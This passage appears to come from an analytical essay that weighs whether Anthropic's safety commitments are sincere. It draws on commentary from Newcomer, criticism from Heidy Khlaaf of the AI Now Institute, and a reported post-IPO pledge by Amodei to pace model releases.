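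Older statements are somewhat more useful. The technology newsletter Newcomer rejects the charge that Anthropic's warnings are a scheme to obtain favourable regulation. It points to the company's long record of concern, including its people's worries about the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic's people voiced these concerns before the company had much to gain from them. This is good evidence of what the founders believed when they started the company, though years of competition could have changed their priorities since.

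Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" as marketing and dropped it as competition grew. She also complains that the company has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Her second criticism weakens the first, because customers pay to avoid ordinary errors, and a company that wanted safety only for its marketing value would have concentrated on them.

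A statement about motives is most useful when it commits the speaker to something that may later become expensive. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's models were safe and would stay under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also said Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. Eleven days later he announced the delay to the next large model, which fits the promise but also pleased investors. Outsiders will learn more about his motives once keeping the promise would lower the share price. Public shareholders cannot vote to make him break it, so he could not say they forced him to.
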